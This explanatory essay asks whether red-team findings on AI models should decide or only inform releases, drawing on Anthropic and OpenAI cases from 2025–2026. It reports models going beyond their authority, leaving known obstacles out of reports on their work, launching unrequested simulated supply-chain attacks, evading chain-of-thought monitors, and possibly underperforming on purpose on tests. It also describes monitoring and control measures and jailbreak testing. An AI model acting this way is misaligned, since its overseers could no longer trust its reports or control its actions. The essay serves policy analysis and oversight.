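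Under the American AI Security Act, whether the developer can launch could depend as much on when the NSA received the model as on the jailbreak. If the developer handed it over on 1 April and the agency used its full extension, the 60 days would end on 31 May. If the NSA recommended repairing the safeguards that day, the launch would stop. If it had not finished its review, the developer could release the model on 1 June with the jailbreak still working.

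## Has a finding ever held back a release?

Since February 2025, developers have delayed, restricted, suspended or cancelled at least six releases because someone found or suspected that a model was dangerous. The companies made five of these decisions themselves, and the US government forced the sixth. Anthropic's 2023 clause provided for a case in which experts defeat the finished product's safeguards, so that it fails a criterion written beforehand. The public record does not show that this happened in any of the six cases.

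The findings were of different kinds. A misuse finding is about the help a person could get from a model. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developer and users intend, and an alignment finding is about what a model does without being asked, such as exceeding the limits of its task. A security finding is about keeping intruders out of a company's systems or keeping models contained within those systems.

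The table lists the six cases. It also includes Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, where a finding led to new safeguards or repairs but no known delay.

| Case | Finding | Who raised it | Written criterion beforehand | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Misuse: might help with biological weapons | Anthropic staff | ASL-3 threshold | The release, briefly |
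| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Misuse: might have reached the ASL-3 threshold | Anthropic | ASL-3 threshold | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Misuse and security: weaknesses in the product | Outside testers | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Misuse: very strong at attacking computer systems | Anthropic | None known | General release |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Misuse: suspected jailbreak | US government | None known | The whole model, for about 18 days |
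| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Misuse: possibly Critical cyber abilities | OpenAI | Critical threshold | Advanced cyber functions, except for vetted users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment: went beyond its authority | OpenAI | None known | The release, permanently |
| New Claude models, November 2026 | Misuse: classifiers too weak | Anthropic | None known | General release, with no end date given |

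### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported the episode, notes that Anthropic was racing its competitors and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

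Anthropic's red-teamers, who were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, tested the model from a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Amodei joined by video. The red-teamers offered to work through the night, finish within 72 hours and keep to the release date. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

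Anthropic's written policy already set a threshold, ASL-3. If the model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it back until stronger safeguards were ready. But a worry delayed the release, and the finding ended the delay. Amodei chose a week of tests over three days, which the policy did not require, and the evidence for that choice is his own recollection. The testers were measuring what the model could do, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have reacted if experts had beaten its safeguards.

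Three months later, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, announced the same day, did not need them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

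The written threshold determined what Anthropic did with Opus 4 but didn't delay its release, because the safeguards were ready. Bloomberg Businessweek had reported that the company expected to reach ASL-3 soon and was already strengthening its defences. A rule can therefore change a product without delaying its release, and counting only delayed releases misses that effect.

The rule still costs money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers Anthropic began using in mid-2025 to block help with biological weapons make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

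### Restrictions on models that are good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had done so well on tests of attacking computer systems that the company thought the risk of a general release outweighed the benefit. This was a judgement about one model, and version 3 of Anthropic's policy did not require it. Two months later Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public under the name Claude Fable 5.

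OpenAI did have a written threshold, the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, when it reached a similar point with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's own scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent. On a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and Sol 55.9 per cent.

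OpenAI released Astra 27 days after that determination, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers. The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, gives the example of writing a working exploit to prove that a software flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists gradual access to such capabilities through a programme called Daybreak, so the restriction had no end date for the general public.

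OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both the threshold and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons for tightening its controls, so their effects are hard to separate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

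Most of the new controls were meant for models that exceed their instructions or break out of a test, and had little to do with malicious customers. OpenAI would have needed them after July even if Astra had been no better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and automated investigators that follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

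An outsider who knew of the 7 August determination could have predicted from the framework that OpenAI would add safeguards before release, but not how long the delay would last or which functions OpenAI would withhold.

UK AISI published a further finding on 28 September, 25 days after the release, so outsiders could not consider it before the launch. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, all fully simulated, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. Because the classifiers were off, the figure indicates what could happen if they failed, not how the product behaves for customers. It is also an alignment finding, since the model attacked without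 being asked.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after releasing it. *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* (Sekulich, 2026), a BBC article, reported that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers.

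Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but that they had not identified specific concerns. This account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company was in a separate lawsuit with the administration over an order that government agencies stop using its tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the jailbreak contributed to the Fable 5 order and how much the dispute did.

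If the jailbreak was real, this case is close to what the 2023 clause was meant to catch, except that the jailbreak was discovered after release. Anthropic's 2023 policy would usually have let the model stay available during a repair, whereas the government's order made it unavailable at once. The order also gave Anthropic no published criterion to meet, and a company that doesn't know what officials found can't easily show that it has fixed the problem.

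The order also complicates the earlier account of American law. Congress had passed no law making release depend on a safety test, yet the government got a model off the market within days by restricting who could use it.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Amodei made the clearest admission that weak safeguards have held back a release on 30 November 2026. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

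The pause partly resembles what the 2023 clause required. The finding was about safeguards rather than abilities, it came before release, and Anthropic responded by withholding the models. But nothing public shows that experts had defeated the safeguards or that Anthropic had written down its standard beforehand. The clause can't have compelled the pause either, because Anthropic had removed it nine months earlier, and the policy no longer required a failed test to stop a release.

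The passage omits most of what an outsider would need to assess the decision: which models were involved, who tested the classifiers, what got past them, how far short they fell, and what result would end the pause. Staff may have written down the standard before they ran the tests, or they may have looked at the results and decided that they were uncomfortable. "We believe" is compatible with either. The difference matters for the next release because only a written standard would bind the company when the launch is more valuable or the shortfall is smaller.

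Some news reports confused this pause with another delay described in the same essay. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson treats the two as one and says the release was delayed by six weeks. Business Today and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, present them as separate decisions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, covers the training delay and quotes Amodei as saying that no specific security incident or concern had prompted it.

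| | Release pause | Training delay |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | New frontier models that Anthropic would otherwise have put on general sale | A model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain |
| Reason given | Misuse classifiers fell short of the company's standard | More time to protect model weights and improve alignment |
| Prompted by a finding? | Yes | No, according to Amodei |
| When it ends | When the classifiers are good enough | January at the earliest |

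The release pause and the training delay are separate. Anthropic has not promised to put the paused models on sale in January. Amodei said that no finding lay behind the training delay, but that does not rule out a finding behind the release pause.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls. Better misuse classifiers on the public product would not have been enough, because the model's users were employees.

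The release pause is narrower than some headlines suggest. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company is postponing some launches. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay does not change the availability of Anthropic's current models either. Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to the release pause by 3 December, when that article came out.

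Six days before the essay, Axios reported on internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), its main finding was that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models to the public. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* adds that some wanted to limit access to the models, while others wanted to halt further training. These are second-hand summaries of anonymous sources, but the Anthropic account fits what Amodei then disclosed.

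An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model can still be stolen or act without permission, but the claim is much less true of misuse by the public, because people without access to a model can't ask it for help with a weapon.

There is also a commercial reason to be careful with the announcement. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that sceptics wondered whether AI companies talked about danger to make their technology seem more powerful. Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when Amodei published his essay, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have moved the price, and a company does lose sales when it postpones a finished product. Still, outsiders have only Amodei's word that the delays happened and were costly.

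Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with what it calls employee-like access, though thezvi argues that the access is more limited than that because the company also wants to protect its intellectual property. If one of these evaluators confirmed what the classifier tests had found and what result would end the pause, Amodei's statement would be much stronger evidence.

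### GPT-6.1 Astra and what changed before GPT-6.2

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

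Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes two faults that OpenAI identified in the scrapped model. It was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. Neither fault requires a malicious user or a jailbreak. The model could enter systems it had no permission to use while doing an ordinary job for a customer. An expert trying to extract weapons advice might never have noticed the problem, so this case is evidence that alignment findings can stop a release, but not that misuse findings can.

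OpenAI does not seem to have published a bar before the decision, so Jain's "bar" may have been a number or a general impression. The company at first described the decision as a delay, but it never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November, nearly two months later.

OpenAI changed its procedures in the meantime. In late September it had also paused training its most advanced models, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes separate protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour once the public has access.

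The evidence that the model itself improved is weaker. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card (the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model), which states that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. But these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last model released, and GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1.

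GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi infers that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because scores become less trustworthy as models get better at spotting tests. That inference may be too strong for tests the models did not recognise, but models' ability to spot tests is a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of equal safety.

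OpenAI therefore seems to have released GPT-6.2 based on alignment results similar to those of a model already on the market, along with more monitoring and tighter containment. No public evidence shows that GPT-6.2 passed a test that GPT-6.1 had failed.

The hold apparently delayed OpenAI but did not put it at a lasting disadvantage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A company that expects a better model within two months can drop a flawed one more easily than a company whose next model is a year away.

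### Releases that went ahead despite adverse findings

OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra despite an adverse misuse finding. It disclosed in the system card that jailbreak resistance had regressed in both Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse before releasing them. thezvi credits the company with reporting the problem plainly but considers it only partly fixed. OpenAI also tightened access to the less restricted cyber version, which at launch was to go only to a small, separately approved group.

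Within about two weeks of that launch, Anthropic disclosed its pause. Both companies had found weaknesses in their safeguards before release. OpenAI made repairs and went ahead with its release, while Anthropic paused until it could make its own repairs. Both decisions could be right if OpenAI's regression was mild and Anthropic's shortfall was severe. Without published measurements and a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the companies faced different problems or tolerated different levels of risk.

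The biological findings on GPT-6.2 were also mixed. Scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High level fell slightly, but Sequitur Research, one of the outside evaluators, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. He thinks this explanation best fits the data, but it has not been established. OpenAI kept the model at the High level for biology and said it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical. Its decision therefore depended partly on which of the two conflicting measurements it believed.

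In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully meeting that condition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy did not include the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the original commitment also covered.

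A marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, but the main version history did not mention it. The revision was seven months old, so it can't have been a last-minute response to Opus 4's test results. Still, the 2023 promise was a written condition that would have held back Opus 4 until staff had finished the definitions, and Anthropic removed the condition before it could apply to the model.

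In a milder case, outside testers reported weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them and launched the product in July 2025 with no publicly known delay. That is a sensible outcome for a flaw that engineers can repair in a day or two, provided that someone then attacks the repaired version.

Broader complaints about skipped testing are harder to assess. Researchers and other experts told CNBC in May 2025 that companies were taking shortcuts and skipping rigorous tests in pursuit of profit. They may well have been right, but a general complaint doesn't show that a particular developer released a particular model untested.

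### How often did a written criterion decide?

A written criterion explains a company's decision to hold back a model if someone who knew the criterion and the finding could have predicted that decision. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra is the strongest of the six cases. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on a Critical model, and the company delayed the model to build them and withheld its most dangerous functions from the public. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a second reason to hold the model back.

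Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial example of a finding holding back a release. The ASL-3 threshold defined what Anthropic's staff should test for and gave them grounds for raising the alarm, but Amodei chose how long to delay the release, and the model turned out to be below the threshold.

As far as outsiders can tell, the other four holds came from judgements made at the time. Anthropic weighed the risks and benefits of Mythos Preview. The government acted on a suspected jailbreak in Fable 5 without telling the company what its concerns were. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below a standard the company had not published, and Anthropic found that its own classifiers fell below a standard it did not specify.

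A written criterion clearly contributed to two holds out of six, and for Claude Opus 4 it led to safeguards but not a hold. In all three cases the criterion was a threshold for what the model could do. No published criterion for how well safeguards must withstand expert attack has demonstrably stopped any of these releases. However, weak safeguards were the stated reason for Anthropic's November pause and the apparent reason for the suspension of Fable 5.

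These six cases are a small and skewed sample. All of them involve Anthropic or OpenAI, which both publicise their caution, and the public knows the details of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay largely because Amodei described them to a reporter. If a model fails a test months before its launch date is announced, the company can fix it quietly, and nobody outside will count that as a delay. Findings have therefore probably held back more than six releases, and the share held back because of written rules may be higher or lower than in these six.

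With Mythos Preview and the November pause, Anthropic chose to hold back models that its published policy would apparently have let it release. The same discretion allows it to end the November pause whenever its leaders are satisfied with the classifiers, and no rule described above requires them to publish the test result they relied on.

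## Should a red-team finding decide, or only inform, a release?

Anthropic's leaders can end their November pause when they choose, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether a company should have that freedom. Some want a rule that blocks a release after a successful expert attack until the developer has fixed the model. Others want the company's leaders to weigh the attack along with everything else they know, including what the public loses while the release is delayed.

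### The case for a fixed rule

A developer decides on a release when a delay would cost it the most. The lost sales are certain and immediate, but the estimated harm from a weak safeguard may be wrong by a factor of ten, so a manager who wants to launch can choose the low end of the range without lying. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and to decide that keeping up with rivals requires cutting the work a little short. A developer can avoid this by writing a rule months earlier, before anyone has a launch date to defend, that says which red-team findings will block a release.

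A rule also lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promise. Suppose a company promises to withhold its model if any expert gets accurate answers from it to most of a fixed set of questions within 40 hours. If the company then releases the model and reports that one expert did this in 30 hours, any reader can see that it broke the promise. If it had promised only to consider the finding, a reader could dispute its reasoning but could not show that it had broken its word.

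The best evidence for a rule is its effect on staff. When Anthropic replaced its old policy in February 2026, it wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave its classifiers as the example. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explains that the policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer grounds to ask for help from people who mostly had other priorities. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the live product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy, although he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

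He was arguing for a looser policy at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the strict one had achieved. But nobody can know what the company would have done without the rule, and Anthropic notes that some competitors built similar classifiers for biological weapons. Those competitors also had safety frameworks, though none had a clause quite like Anthropic's from 2023. The company may therefore not have needed a strict pass mark to get the work done.

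A company can rewrite its own rule, but Williams and Freund, writing on GovAI's blog in a personal capacity, argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. The company would have had to break the promise or change it in public. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they considered the commitment useful but not very strong.

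### The case for judgement

Anthropic gives practical reasons for preferring judgement. It found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A release rule based on such a threshold may stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

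This is a good argument against relying on a precise capability threshold, but a weaker one against a pass mark for safeguards. It is hard to tell whether a model has made an undergraduate capable of building a weapon, and much easier to tell whether a specialist got eight forbidden answers out of a finished product. Graders can still disagree about how good the answers are, as they might have in Anthropic's first bounty, but they have a transcript to examine.

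Strict rules can also make companies less honest. Williams and Freund point out that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky expects staff to write more frankly about risk when doing so does not have drastic consequences. A company can remove this incentive either by dropping the consequence, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone else make the finding.

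The benefits of release also matter. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic wants "zero tolerance" for help with biological weapons and that this makes its classifiers block a lot of legitimate work. Biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and competitors advertise more permissive products. A pass mark that counts only successful attacks would make this worse, because a developer can nearly always pass by refusing more. Anthropic's 2025 prototype shows how extreme those refusals can become. A workable rule would also need to limit how many harmless requests the product may refuse.

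Delaying a model's release sacrifices much less than refusing it permanently, since most of the benefits are still available six weeks later. The 2023 clause also allowed exceptions for vetted users, who could include the biologists with the most to lose.

### Would a pause leave the least careful company in front?

Anthropic's main reason for version 3 was that one company's restraint could help its least careful rivals. According to Williams and Freund, it feared losing the "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit" if it paused. Amodei calls his alternative a race to the top, in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and so pushes others to adopt them. In the reply to Calvin, he writes that this works far better "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Karnofsky adds that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped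 alone to raise an alarm would have looked deluded and made it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

Critics answer that a careful developer may not stay careful. If it drops its safeguards to keep up with a careless competitor, the public gains little from having it in the lead. This objection applies less to Anthropic, which kept its ASL-3 protections in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but gave up its promise to stop if it could not build stronger ones.

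The argument about rivals also applies more to development than to release. Anthropic was worried about safeguards that one company may be unable to build, and it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". A company that had to stop training until it reached that level might wait years. But when a product fails red-teaming, the company usually has to repair a classifier, and it can keep developing its next model in the meantime.

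Amodei's example suggests that a company can survive such a wait. He writes that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, but it still had one of the leading models in September. The risk of falling behind is therefore a better reason to drop an open-ended promise to stop development than to drop the pass mark for jailbreaks, which Anthropic removed in the same revision.

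But the pass mark would have to be achievable. Karnofsky concluded from the old policy that a target motivates staff when it is ambitious but within reach. Requiring a minimum number of hours of expert effort before the first successful attack would meet that standard better than requiring perfect resistance, which no system in UK AISI's tests has achieved.

### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

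Some of the anger about version 3 concerned trust more than policy. One long-standing critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says they invited him to hold Anthropic to it. Another writes that people made career decisions based on the promise to pause.

Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic was committed regardless of what others did. He says the policies were meant to prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never central to the plan.

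Both sides can quote the 2023 text, since it contained both the pass requirement and the board's power to amend it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and "failed to correct that impression". That seems fair. Readers could have found the exceptions, but staff who compared the commitment to being tied to a mast should have mentioned them.

The critics' strongest point is that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. If they are right, this counts against the version they preferred as well as version 3. No company policy could then be a binding gate, and anyone who wants a binding gate would need a law or a contract. One commenter suggested that the EU's Code of Practice already comes close, because its signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Each company still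 judges what is acceptable, but it cannot remove the requirement from the Code.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of version 3 but became more positive. They see three options for a company that doubts it would pause as promised. It can keep the promise and fall behind. It can keep the promise and use its escape clause, which rewards staff for arguing that the added risk is small. Or it can drop the promise openly and explain more about its decisions. They prefer the third option.

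They still worry that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk would alarm people less than a pause would. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They suggest some easy additions, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for Anthropic's safety goals, and board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. Either would make the company more accountable, but neither would replace the lost pass mark, because both are promises about procedure.

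### "Security theater"

Other critics doubt that red-teaming can support either position. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared real exercises and published research. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, testers, resources and the decisions that followed. Feffer's team concluded that red-teaming was a valuable broad idea, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

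Later work repeats parts of the complaint. For example, Majumdar and colleagues warn about testing done for show, and OpenAI's own researchers call for thresholds set outside the company.

The criticism applies most strongly to promises like the White House commitments of 2023. Anthropic's clause from the same year was much more specific about the test, but not about how to judge the result.

Making release depend on the test can also make the test worse. A developer that must withhold a model when experts succeed benefits when they fail, and it usually picks the experts, sets their hours and grades their answers. The table shows how much those choices matter in a hypothetical case. A skilled tester finds a working jailbreak in a flawed product once every 60 hours on average, and a less skilled one takes ten times as long. The product passes unless a tester finds a jailbreak that the grader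 counts.

| How the developer runs the test | Chance that the flawed product passes |
|---|---|
| Four skilled testers work 60 hours each, and every working jailbreak counts | 2 per cent |
| Less skilled testers replace two of the four | 11 per cent |
| The developer also halves everyone's hours | 33 per cent |
| Graders also dismiss half of the working jailbreaks as too vague | 58 per cent |

Each change is easy to defend because specialists are scarce, the schedule is tight and people disagree about what counts as a detailed answer. In every row, the developer can truthfully announce that experts tried and failed to break the product.

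Routine evaluation gives a developer less reason to weaken the test, because a bad result does not block the launch, but also less reason to act on the result. The "security theater" criticism is therefore a weak argument for choosing judgement over a gate. It better supports having someone other than the developer make the choices in the table, under either system.

### Evaluators inside the company

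Anthropic has begun to give outsiders more access, announcing on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
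|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the upper tiers can publicly challenge redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears design leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company may still share design details when the stakes justify it.

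For misuse, SecureBio is the most important organization in the table. It was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, the chapter closest to the question of whether experts can get past the safeguards. Yet it had the least access and could publish only with Anthropic's permission. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and freedom to publish after the review. By 30 November, according to Johnson, Amodei was listing SecureBio among the evaluators with "employee-like access".

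It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent of the developer. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the same developer. Accenture's role includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so the conflict applies to the kind of test that might hold back a release. The non-profits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funding, which would make them less dependent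 on the company if they can raise enough.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses who examines it. A regulator can also give orders, whereas the rights Anthropic announced for METR cover access and publication and don't include the power to stop a release.

Two exercises show that outsiders with good access can find, in a few weeks, weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, with a similar result. The systems tested are meant to detect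 misbehaving agents, not customers seeking weapons advice.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews give an idea of what outside scrutiny adds when the reviewer cannot block a release. They cover the automation of AI research and the models' own behaviour, so they do not test safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely only on the report's evidence. It agreed with the rating because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic had released the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*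 also criticises Anthropic's surveys of how its staff used the model, and recommends a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

Anthropic was right about the risk, as far as METR could tell, but its published case did not establish this. A reviewer who could withhold approval until the evidence was adequate would have delayed a model that turned out to be safe in this respect. Supporters of judgement can cite that delay as a drawback of strict rules, while supporters of a gate can answer that Anthropic released the model before showing that this was safe.

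The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

METR had much more access for the November review described earlier, in which it agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. In a broader study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

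Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the company's progress would give rivals a roadmap and increase the risk METR was worried about. Red-teaming has the same problem, because a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. In both cases the public has to trust someone who has seen the evidence, so it is more important that the developer does not choose that person.

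The study also showed that outsiders can apply a written threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Cotra could judge this independently because Anthropic had written down in advance what would count. Nobody outside the company can make a similar judgment about the misuse classifiers behind the November pause.

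In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. In thezvi's view, the Trust should request one next time.

### Staged release and testing after launch

A developer can also avoid an all-or-nothing decision by releasing a model in stages. Amodei says that Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners to work on cyberdefence, and that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. His claim is hard to verify from outside, but staged release makes sense where defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. The case for it is weaker in biology, because hospitals cannot fix weaknesses in the human body the way software companies patch programs.

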